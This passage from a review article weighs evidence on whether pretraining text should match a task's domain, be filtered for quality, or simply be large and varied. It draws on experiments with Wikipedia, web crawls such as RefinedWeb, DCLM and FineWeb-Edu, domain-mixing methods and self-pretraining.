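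Some of the results suggest that corpus size does not fully explain the gains. The Indonesian web corpus had 33 times as many tokens as the Indonesian Wikipedia, and the Catalan one only four times as many, yet the gains were almost the same (0.5 and 0.6 points). In Catalan, the model trained on OSCAR, the web corpus, also did about as well as the Wikipedia model with less training. It scored 92.29 after one pass, or about 0.8 billion tokens, while the Wikipedia model scored 92.24 after ten passes, or 2.1 billion tokens.

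*Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained for the same number of steps on Basque Wikipedia and three larger corpora. The Wikipedia model scored lowest on all five tests, including conversational question answering, where its F1 was 27.4 and the others scored between 34.6 and 35.8. But Basque Wikipedia has only 66 million tokens, so the model must have gone through it about 2,000 times, and the result is little evidence about encyclopedic writing itself.

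Two of the other Basque corpora make a fairer comparison because each has about 420 million tokens. CC100 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, while Artetxe and colleagues collected EusCrawl from 33 chosen websites, mostly news outlets, along with Wikipedia. In a blind review, Basque speakers rated about two thirds of EusCrawl's documents as high quality, compared with less than a third of CC100's. Models trained on the two corpora still performed about equally well. Both scored 76.2 at identifying the topics of headlines from *Argia*, a news magazine whose articles are in EusCrawl. The CC100 model led by 63.4 to 57.4 at classifying opinions about vaccines in tweets, though repeated runs varied by about 4 points. The researchers concluded that the size and range of content mattered more than its quality.

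Two years later, *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more languages and reached a similar conclusion. Professional linguists judged 84% of OSCAR's paragraphs to be proper running text, compared with 79% of CC100's. Yet in the five languages tested with trained models, CC100 gave the best results and OSCAR the worst, and quality showed no benefit even after accounting for corpus size. All the models started from XLM-R, which had already been trained on CC100, so the new text had less to add than it would in a model trained from scratch. The usual argument for Wikipedia is that its prose is clean and edited, but in these experiments text quality alone made little difference.

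### Removing one domain at a time

Developers rarely train on Wikipedia alone now, so it is more practical to ask what it adds to a mixture. To test this, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile's 22 sources into nine domains. They pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus, then nine more, each without a different domain. All ten trained for the same number of steps, so text from the remaining domains replaced the missing one. The researchers fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions and tested it on 27 question-answering sets, grouped by the source of their text.

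The table shows how far each removal moved the average score on a group of tests, compared with the model trained on everything. OpenWeb, like WebText, consists of pages linked from Reddit. (The shares refer to the team's own de-duplicated copy of the Pile and differ from those in its official mixture.)

| Domain removed | Share of data | Wikipedia tests | Web tests | Biomedical tests | Academic tests | All tests |
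|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.5 | −3.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −0.3 | −3.0 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Legal text | 9% | −2.7 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −6.3 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
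| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −5.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Social (chat logs, subtitles, email) | 1% | −0.8 | −3.7 | +0.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 |

Removing Wikipedia lowered scores on the Wikipedia tests by 1.3 points, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 3.2 and removing books by 3.5. On academic tests, the model did worse without Common Crawl and slightly better without academic papers. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a varied source often helps more than a targeted one, even on tests in the targeted domain. They advised developers to collect more books and varied web pages, and to leave out as little as possible.

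One objection is that the removals were very unequal in size. Common Crawl made up about thirteen times as much of the data as Wikipedia, but removing it lowered scores on the Wikipedia tests by only two and a half times as many points. Wikipedia was therefore about five times as valuable per percentage point of data removed. That would be a strong argument for matching if the small differences were reliable, but the same calculation makes chat logs, subtitles and email slightly more valuable for Wikipedia questions than Wikipedia itself.

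The web test results give more reason to suspect noise. Every removal lowered their average by at least 2.5 points, even when only 1% of the data was missing. The researchers trained a model on the full Pile only once, and that model most likely did well on these tests by chance. The 5.3-point loss after removing Wikipedia is especially odd, because four of the seven web tests also count as Wikipedia tests. If the figures are plain averages, either the other three web tests lost more than 7 points each on average, or the tests that count only as Wikipedia tests improved when Wikipedia was removed. Removing Wikipedia also raised scores by 7.2 points on a group of tests made by altering questions from three of the Wikipedia tests.

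Comparing the removals with one another is safer than comparing them with the full model. On that comparison, removing Wikipedia ranked in the middle for damage to the Wikipedia tests, with four removals hurting them more and four hurting them less. Fine-tuning may have hidden some of the loss, because the answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so every model saw encyclopedia text before the tests. Removing Common Crawl did the most harm overall and was the only removal to lower scores in all seven groups of tests. Size alone does not explain this, since removing almost as much code and mathematics made hardly any difference, although none of the tests involved programming.

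In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Dropping the lowest-scoring 9% of pages raised the average score on the question-answering tests by 2.5 points. Keeping only the 46% of pages that most resembled those sources raised the average by just 0.7 points, and the score on Wikipedia tests was 1.2 points lower than with no filter.

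They also ran the filter in reverse, removing the top-scoring 27% of pages. Scores on the Wikipedia tests fell by 5.0 points, far more than they fell when Wikipedia was removed from the Pile. The two figures come from different corpora, but together they suggest that a web crawl contains much of the text that prepares a model for encyclopedic questions. The crawl's other pages also seem to matter, since narrowing it to encyclopedia-like text brought no further gain.

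### Tests without fine-tuning

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), who planned the large multilingual model BLOOM, compared pretraining datasets in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens from the Pile, C4 or the English part of OSCAR, then tested the models on 27 tasks without fine-tuning or solved examples. Average accuracy was 42.79% with the Pile, 42.77% with C4 and 41.72% with OSCAR, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

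Le Scao and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that adding curated sources to web text improves on Common Crawl alone. Their model trained on C4, which comes entirely from Common Crawl, scored only 0.02 points below their model trained on the Pile. Another team's model of the same size, also trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, scored 0.5 points below theirs. The gap was larger between C4 and OSCAR, two web corpora that were cleaned differently. Li and colleagues later directly tested adding curated sources and found that it helped weaker crawls but slightly hurt their own well-filtered one.

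Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) found much larger differences in Korean in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They used the corpus of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3. Much of that corpus came from a single web company, which made it easy to separate blogs, forums, news and a question-and-answer site. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each source and on several combinations, using the same vocabulary throughout.

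One test was KorQuAD, a Korean counterpart of SQuAD with passages from Korean Wikipedia. The model received a passage and four solved questions, then had to answer a fifth. In another test, it had to identify the topics of news headlines after receiving 70 solved examples. The researchers also fine-tuned most of the models on the headlines, using a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

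| Pretraining corpus | Tokens available | KorQuAD, few-shot (exact match) | Headlines, few-shot (F1) | Headlines, fine-tuned (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 billion | 56.17 | 59.57 | 86.47 |
| All sources, small sample | 6 billion | 36.72 | 30.24 | – |
| Blogs | 150 billion | 50.74 | 60.68 | 86.21 |
| Blogs, small sample | 27 billion | 10.91 | 48.19 | – |
| Forums | 82.5 billion | 3.12 | 11.04 | 85.45 |
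| News | 73.1 billion | 0.14 | 14.36 | 86.57 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27 billion | 4.85 | 9.23 | 84.46 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 0.71 | 27.99 | 82.37 |
| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedias | 28.7 billion | 42.09 | 42.84 | 84.00 |
| Question-and-answer site and forums | 109.5 billion | 38.45 | 56.96 | 87.52 |
| Forums and news | 150 billion | 8.95 | 8.19 | 86.37 |

The model trained on encyclopedias, including Korean Wikipedia, answered almost none of the questions about Korean Wikipedia passages, while the model trained on blogs answered half of them. The encyclopedia corpus was tiny, and its model began to overfit so early that Shin and colleagues used a version from a sixth of the way through training. That version still predicted unseen encyclopedia text better than any other single-source model, but it had not learned to use solved examples.

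The better evidence for variety comes from corpora of similar size. Models trained on about 27 billion tokens from a single source (blogs, forums, news, comments or the question-and-answer site) scored between 0.8 and 13.0 on KorQuAD. A model trained on the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias together, with barely more text, scored 42.09. Even a model trained on only 6 billion tokens sampled from all the sources scored 36.72, more than three times the score of the model trained on 27 billion tokens of blogs.

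Variety did not always help, since forums and news together failed on both few-shot tests. Doubling the blog text from 27 to 54 billion tokens raised exact match from 10.91 to 49.13, which suggests a threshold below which a model misses the pattern of question and answer. Each KorQuAD figure comes from a single run, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but gaps of 30 or 40 points are hard to attribute to chance.

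Fine-tuning nearly erased the differences. On headlines, the blog model led the news model by 46 points when the models were given only solved examples, but after fine-tuning the news model led by 0.4 points. This may be why studies that fine-tune their models, such as the one by Longpre and colleagues, find that the corpus has only small effects.

### The reply from those who favor matching

The most persuasive reply is that varied corpora do well because they contain text that matches the test. On this account, the experiments compare a broad corpus containing many relevant pages with a small source that matches the test mainly in name. Longpre and colleagues explain the results of their academic tests similarly, saying that Common Crawl, OpenWeb and books cover so many subjects that removing the academic papers still leaves a lot of academic content. The damage from removing encyclopedia-like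 pages from C4 also fits this account.

In the Korean experiments, the model trained only on question-and-answer text translated Korean into English better than any other single-source model, and better than the model trained on all sources. This may be because about 2.5% of the entries in its corpus were questions from Korean speakers about English, many with a sentence in both languages. A similar overlap with the task may explain the result for questions paired with encyclopedias, since the questions share KorQuAD's format and the encyclopedias share its subject matter. That explanation is less convincing for the pairing of the question-and-answer site with forums, which did nearly as well without an encyclopedia.

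Even in the removal study, matching pretraining text to the test domain helped when the domain was specialized and its corpus was large. Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical tests by 5.8 points, more than removing Common Crawl did, though Common Crawl was almost twice as large.

Models also did better when their pretraining text was closer in date to the test text, and using broad web text did not make up for a gap. Longpre and colleagues built four versions of C4 from crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested the resulting models on news, tweets and scientific papers sorted by year. With the fine-tuning text held constant, each year between the pretraining text and the test text lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. A year's gap between the fine-tuning text and the test text lowered them by 2.8 points. The effect of pretraining date was close to zero in models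 with 20 million parameters, so it may grow with model size.

None of these experiments is a fair test of encyclopedia text on encyclopedic questions. The French experiment had no such questions, the Basque and Korean encyclopedias were too small, and Wikipedia was only 2% of the Pile. The T5 comparison came closer, and Wikipedia did very slightly better than C4 on SQuAD.

The BETR experiments test more directly whether varied text works better than text closely matched to a benchmark. Training on pages selected for TriviaQA gave much higher scores on that benchmark than training on unselected web text. Varied text can therefore outperform small sources such as Wikipedia even on targeted benchmarks, but not text carefully chosen for the benchmark. Because such selection can lower scores on other benchmarks, a developer who cannot predict a model's tasks still has good reason to prefer a varied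 corpus.

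## The case for filtering the web well instead of adding curated sources

Those who favor filtering argue that a crawl of the whole web already holds plenty of good text, including explanations of most things an encyclopedia covers. Developers add Wikipedia, books or research papers to a web corpus because they expect edited text to teach a model more than the average web page does. In the view of those who favor filtering, these sources add little if a filter can find the good web pages, and each source takes labor to process and runs out quickly. Two comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, provide the main evidence. Later experiments found that filters also change the mix of topics and formats in the training data, which brings this view closer to the case for domain match.

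### RefinedWeb

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) challenged the belief, held by most developers at the time, that web text alone could not produce a strong general-purpose model. It did so partly for practical reasons. By the estimates of the time, training a model as large as GPT-3 efficiently required at least 3.5 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as C4 or the Pile contained and far more than any collection of hand-picked sources.

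The researchers started from the raw HTML of Common Crawl pages and extracted the main text, leaving out menus and advertisements. They then used simple rules to remove pages that were not in English, were repetitive or looked like machine-generated spam. Finally, they deleted near-duplicate pages and any run of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. About a tenth of the documents remained, containing 5 trillion tokens in total. The researchers avoided classifiers that judge quality, because these can introduce biases. They also excluded Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of research papers, because they expected developers to combine RefinedWeb with such sources.

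They compared the corpora by training models of the same design on each one. The models with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, and those with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, with no solved examples in the prompt. The tests were HellaSwag, PIQA, two sets of science questions, a test of what words in a sentence refer to, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

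| Pretraining corpus | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but with duplicates | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| RefinedWeb, neither filtered nor de-duplicated | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| OSCAR, 2021 release | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| OSCAR, 2022 release | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |

The Pile, the only curated corpus in the table, did worse than C4 and RefinedWeb at both sizes. But RefinedWeb beat C4 by only 0.5 and 0.2 points, despite much more elaborate processing. Its main advantage over C4 was its size, since C4 has only about 360 billion tokens by the same team's count.

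Repetition explains part of the Pile's poor result. When Penedo and colleagues applied their own filtering and duplicate removal to the Pile, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4 to 55.2, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to RefinedWeb. The same treatment raised C4 to 56.4. The choice of tests may also matter, since the Pile had scored marginally higher than C4 on the 27 tasks that Le Scao and colleagues used, and they had concluded that curated sources help.

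The researchers then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. On a wider range of tests, these matched GPT-3 models, and the smaller one clearly beat a model of the same size that the team had trained on the Pile. This was good evidence that web text alone could be enough. The developers still trained the main Falcon models on a mixture of 84% web text and 16% curated sources, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

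### Adding curated sources to a filtered crawl

The RefinedWeb experiments compared whole corpora, so they didn't show what happens when a developer adds curated sources to good web text. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 as part of their work on DCLM-Baseline. They trained models on several web corpora alone, and on mixtures in which about a third of the text came from Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer network StackExchange, arXiv and computer code. The additions improved results for the weakly filtered crawls, including C4 and RefinedWeb, but lowered the average score for DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

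That score averages 22 tests, each rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. The tests include HellaSwag, PIQA, school science questions and several symbolic puzzles. Some draw on encyclopedic material, including SQuAD, questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. But the average leaves out MMLU and the closed-book versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It also includes no code-writing test, although code was one of the added sources.

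The average could therefore have fallen even if the model had become better at answering encyclopedic questions. The experiment also added five sources at once, so the drop may have little to do with Wikipedia. The BETR experiments suggest that the code and research papers caused it instead, since pages resembling those did more harm than pages resembling Wikipedia.

The total amount of training text was fixed, so every token from a curated source replaced a token of filtered web text. Li and colleagues had also compared several filters on these tests before choosing one, which gave the filtered pages an advantage over Wikipedia. Their result still counts strongly against the idea that edited sources always help. Models scored better when a third of the training run, a large share, went to well-filtered web pages instead of curated sources.

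A smaller amount of Wikipedia might have helped, and developers still include it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes models for phones and similar devices, combines DCLM and FineWeb-Edu with Wikipedia and arXiv papers. The mixture may be mostly a precaution, but Wikipedia is so small that including it adds little to the training.

### Educational and conversational web text

A filter has to favor some kinds of page over others. The FineWeb-Edu filter favors educational pages, while the DCLM-Baseline filter favors simple explanations and answers to instructions. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting corpora by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each. It also tested two mixtures of them.

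| Test | Subject | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | School science | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday activities | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
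| PIQA | Physical objects | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests of academic knowledge, and DCLM-Baseline did better on the three tests of everyday knowledge. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to FineWeb-Edu's educational content and DCLM-Baseline's more varied, conversational style. They chose the mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu for SmolLM2 because it kept most of both advantages.

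Some of the gaps are too small to trust. The mixture with 40% FineWeb-Edu scored below both of its ingredients on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA, in one case by 1.8 points, most likely by chance. The 4-point gaps on ARC and CommonsenseQA are more convincing. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also applied both filters to its own crawl and trained 1-billion-parameter models. Each test had the same winner as before except OpenBookQA, where DCLM's filter led by 0.6 points.

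This contrast is the closest current equivalent to the old one between encyclopedia text and everyday web text. Developers now choose how much of a crawl should read like teaching material, rather than choosing between Wikipedia and a crawl. Educational text helps on exam questions and more conversational text helps on questions about daily life, which is the direction one would expect from the common claim.

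The likeness is loose, however. FineWeb-Edu's filter scores text on its usefulness in a classroom, so a lesson plan or a clear forum answer can do well without resembling an encyclopedia article. DCLM's filter favors explanations, and many of its example texts are conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which are very different from slangy, sarcastic tweets. The tests don't match the old contrast either, because none of the six involves interpreting casual online writing or answering the kind of factual question found in TriviaQA.

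In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both raised MMLU scores, from 30.3 without a filter to 34.3 and 33.4 respectively. But on HellaSwag, FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered the score from 57.5 to 56.0, while DCLM's raised it to 59.0. A filter for educational value apparently removes pages that help a model understand everyday activities.

### Finding the best mixture of topics and formats

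To see what a filter removes, we need a way to describe what a crawl contains. Wettig and colleagues built one, WebOrganizer, which sorts pages by 24 topics, such as health, history, and science and technology, and by 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. A recipe for lentil soup would count as food by topic and as a tutorial by format.

Sorting billions of pages with a large language model would be far too expensive, so the researchers trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to do the sorting. They had one model label a million pages and a larger, more accurate one label another 80,000, then trained the classifiers to predict those labels. They used the classifiers to sort a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens.

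Topic and format were nearly independent in the crawl. On a scale from 0, where knowing a page's topic gives no information about its format, to 1, where each determines the other, they scored 0.10. Groups of pages formed from their embeddings overlapped with topics much more than with formats (0.46 against 0.13). Methods that select pages by embedding similarity, such as BETR, may therefore respond more to subject matter than to style.

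The next step was to find out which mixture of domains suits a given test. Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture was out of the question, so Wettig and colleagues adapted a method called RegMix, which estimates the effect of a mixture from many small training runs:

1. They trained 512 models on different mixtures of the 24 topics. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned from 1 billion tokens.
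2. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, in bits per byte. Models this small can hardly answer exam questions, but their prediction errors still differ enough to compare.
3. They fitted a regression, made of many small decision trees, that estimates this error from the 24 proportions in a mixture.
4. They searched for the mixture with the lowest estimated error.

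They repeated the whole procedure for formats. The search in the last step solves this problem:

p* = argmin f(p), subject to p_i ≤ 6.5 c_i and Σ p_i = 1

Here p_i is the share of domain i in the mixture, c_i is its share in the crawl, and f is the fitted regression. The limit of 6.5 keeps the search from choosing a mixture that needs more text from a domain than the crawl can supply.

The best mixtures for the two tests were very different. The MMLU mixture had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and among formats it had more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, the search increased home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and above all tutorials. The increase in tutorials is unsurprising, because HellaSwag takes many of its descriptions from how-to articles. The MMLU result fits the common claim less well, because forums help with exam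 questions even though they are online writing.

The researchers combined the two sets of domains by multiplying their proportions. If the best mixture had 20% health pages and 10% tutorials, health tutorials would make up 2%. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, using mixtures designed for MMLU and HellaSwag together. The average in the table also includes seven tests that they didn't use to choose the mixtures.

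| Selection method | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC, hard questions | CommonsenseQA | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 57.5 | 34.0 | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| Topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 40.6 | 61.3 | 53.7 |
| Formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 38.8 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 42.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, with topics and formats | 34.2 | 62.5 | 43.3 | 63.0 | 56.2 |
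| DCLM's filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| DCLM's filter, with topics and formats | 33.8 | 63.1 | 42.2 | 62.7 | 56.1 |

Changing only the proportions of topics and formats raised the average by 3.0 points, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu's filter did. The method sampled pages at random within each pair of topic and format, without regard to how well written they were.

The table also helps separate the effects of subject matter and style, which the BETR experiments could not do. Adjusting topics raised the score on hard science questions by 6.6 points and slightly lowered the HellaSwag score. Adjusting formats raised the science score by only 1.9 points and the HellaSwag score by 3.4. A page's subject seems to matter more than its style for science questions, and less for HellaSwag.

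Adding the mixture to FineWeb-Edu's filter raised HellaSwag from 56.0 to 62.5 and left MMLU almost unchanged. In these runs, the filter selected the best pages within each domain, and the mixture set how much of each domain to include. The weakness on everyday activities therefore came from how much of each domain the filter kept, and developers can correct it without giving up the filter.

Wettig and colleagues caution that their predictions are based on a modest number of small, noisy runs, and that the best mixture may change for larger models. Larger projects have still adopted the approach. One of them, which Held (2026) describes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, used about 1,000 small training runs.

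### How much of a filter's gain comes from its choice of domains

WebOrganizer can also be used to test how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of domains. Wettig and colleagues measured the proportions of topics and formats in the text that each filter kept. They then sampled pages at random from the original crawl in those same proportions and trained models on them. These samples matched the filter's mix of domains but not its choice of individual pages. The table shows how much of each filter's improvement the models reproduced.

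| Proportions copied from the filter | FineWeb-Edu, MMLU | FineWeb-Edu, nine tests | DCLM, MMLU | DCLM, nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 55% | 29% | 41% | 9% |
| Formats | 63% | 33% | 35% | 16% |
| Topics and formats | 73% | 84% | 56% | 35% |

On average, FineWeb-Edu's filter works mostly by changing the mixture of domains, while DCLM's seems to depend more on selecting the right pages within each domain. The exact percentages are uncertain because the gains are small. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average by 2.6 points, so an error of a quarter of a point would change its 84% figure by about ten percentage points.

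The 35% figure for DCLM probably underestimates the role of domain. The method uses only 24 formats, so a patient explanation and a one-line insult can both count as forum posts. A filter that keeps explanations and drops insults is selecting a kind of text, but this method would attribute the gain to the quality of individual pages. Finer categories would presumably attribute some of that gain to domain.

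These results weaken the contrast between good filtering and domain matching, because a developer who uses FineWeb-Edu's filter is largely choosing domains that suit exams. Wettig and colleagues similarly argue that MMLU and HellaSwag favor such different domains that text can't be "high-quality" for both in the same way.

The filters also made the models worse at predicting held-out text, which average test scores don't show. Perplexity rose from 12.1 without a filter to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 14.0 with DCLM's. Copying only the filtered corpora's domain proportions raised it to no more than 12.9. Choosing individual pages therefore moves a corpus much further from the ordinary web than rebalancing its domains does.

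Some developers now sort pages by domain before judging them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes exact duplicates from 245 billion web pages and splits the rest by domain. The developers wrote separate scoring instructions for each domain, so a recipe is not judged by the standards of a physics lecture. A language model followed these instructions to score a sample of pages from 0 to 4. The developers then used the scores to measure how much each filter raised average quality for a given amount of text removed.

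### The gain from better web data

Patel and Han (2026) estimated how much improvements in data have contributed to overall progress in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

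Compared with the 2019 data, the newest data reduced the computation a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12. Better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The gain probably had little to do with corpus size. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens, and later ones such as UltraFineWeb are far larger. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 10¹⁹ operations would cover training a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. That is less text than even OpenWebText contains, so the improvement most likely came from what is in the newer corpora.

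Part of the twelvefold gain may come from selecting text that matches the tests, so it isn't a measure of general quality. The classifiers behind some recent corpora learned to predict which pages improve a model's performance, usually measured on tests much like these ten. Patel and Han also warn that the benefit may be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages. Strict filtering can even hurt large models if it leaves so little text that they must train on it dozens of times.

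Data selection can also save computation without improving a model's final performance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancement or Acceleration?* that if a developer wants a model to do well on the same kind of text as the unfiltered corpus, selection can reduce the amount of training text needed, but no selection improves final performance. Final performance can improve only when the target text differs from the corpus. A developer can check for this in advance by comparing the prediction error of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus on that corpus and on the target text.

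By this reasoning, a filter that raises final exam scores does so because exams differ from the average web page. Filtering again looks like a way of matching the domain. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing the target deserves more attention.

### Keeping more of the crawl

The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discard about 90% of the data. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that this leaves too little for long training runs, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3.1. To replace curated sources in such runs, filtering has to find more good text as well as reject bad text.

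*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a method in which a language model receives the raw HTML of a page and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. Older pipelines extract text with fixed rules and then filter it, so they are likely to discard a page whose text comes out garbled.

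This method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same Common Crawl pages. DCLM's final filter keeps about a tenth of the pages that reach it, so the pages it rejected probably can't account for the whole 13.5-fold increase. The method probably also recovered text that earlier steps had removed or garbled.

Liang reports that the additional text did not lower quality. At 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, models trained on the new dataset had lower prediction error than models trained on either of the older ones, by up to 12.9% in bits per byte across two sets of evaluations. The DCLM mixing test used accuracy scores instead, and a 12.9% drop in prediction error doesn't translate directly into a number of correct answers.

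Running a large model on every page of the web would take too much compute, so the method has a second version that uses three small models trained to imitate the large one. The largest has 68 million parameters, and together they matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions about which pages to keep. Surprisingly, this version gave better results than the original, lowering the best prediction error by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. It produced Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, enough for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's without repeating any text.

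These comparisons are between web corpora, so they offer evidence about how much useful text a crawl contains, but not about whether adding Wikipedia would help. They do remove one practical reason for using curated sources, the shortage of well-filtered web text. Developers still have to choose a domain, but that choice now depends partly on how they word the filter's specification. An instruction to keep informative text, for example, could easily exclude the jokes and complaints that a model needs to understand tweets.

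## The case that amount of text and training method matter more than domain

Skeptics about domain note that corpora rarely differ in domain alone. Training usually repeats a small corpus more often than a large one. Some corpora consist of single sentences and others of whole articles. Developers also change the training task between models. Any of these differences can change a model's score, and the evidence shows that they often matter as much as the source of the text. However, some of the skeptics' best experiments also support matching the domain of the pretraining text to the task.

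### Pretraining on a task's own text

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested whether pretraining works mainly by passing on what is in a huge outside corpus. If it does, a model without one should do badly. For each of ten classification datasets, they pretrained a new model only on the training examples, joined together without their labels. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples with the labels restored. They call this self-pretraining.

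Most of their experiments used ELECTRA, a 14-million-parameter model that learns by spotting words that another network has swapped into a text. They compared self-pretraining with the released ELECTRA, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books. They also pretrained models on random samples of Wikipedia the same size as each dataset.

| Task and source of text | Size | No pretraining | Task's own text | Wikipedia, same size | Wikipedia and books |
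|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, news | 27 MB | 91.75 | 94.34 | 93.51 | 93.72 |
| Duplicate questions, online forum | 43 MB | 82.93 | 90.66 | 89.16 | 90.34 |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia comments | 59 MB | 97.83 | 98.49 | 98.35 | 98.53 |
| Inference, many sources | 65 MB | 65.49 | 78.39 | 78.64 | 82.29 |
| Sentiment, tweets | 114 MB | 63.75 | 67.04 | 65.52 | 66.95 |
| Paraphrases, Wikipedia | 139 MB | 50.00 | 97.53 | 97.42 | 97.30 |
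| Topics, Wikipedia | 151 MB | 98.59 | 99.22 | 99.18 | 99.11 |
| Linking words, web crawl | 293 MB | 17.00 | 22.38 | 22.47 | 24.55 |
| Topics, forum answers | 461 MB | 61.94 | 65.26 | 64.37 | 64.55 |
| Sentiment, product reviews | 1,427 MB | 93.86 | 96.27 | 95.82 | 96.13 |

(Most scores are accuracy. The tweet and toxicity tasks use other measures, also scaled to 100.)

Pretraining on the task's own text worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia and books on seven of the ten datasets, with roughly 10 to 500 times less text. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger RoBERTa design, the task's own text did better on five. They conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning to predict words rather than from knowledge in a large corpus. This is consistent with the results from small Wikipedia samples, where 27 megabytes gave almost 90% of the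 full corpus's improvement on news topics.

The same table contains good evidence for domain match. Pretraining on a task's own text beat pretraining on an equal amount of Wikipedia on eight of the ten datasets. The difference almost disappeared on the paraphrase and topic datasets drawn from Wikipedia (0.11 and 0.04 points), as expected if similarity between the pretraining text and the task text matters. It was between 0.45 and 1.52 points on the datasets drawn from news, tweets, forums and reviews. Krishna and colleagues also fine-tuned each self-pretrained model on the other nine datasets. Nearly any pretraining text helped, but the best model for a dataset was usually the one pretrained on it.

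Differences this small may partly reflect chance. The researchers split the forum questions into two random halves and pretrained a model on each. The halves had the same domain and size, but one model scored about 4 points higher than the other after fine-tuning.

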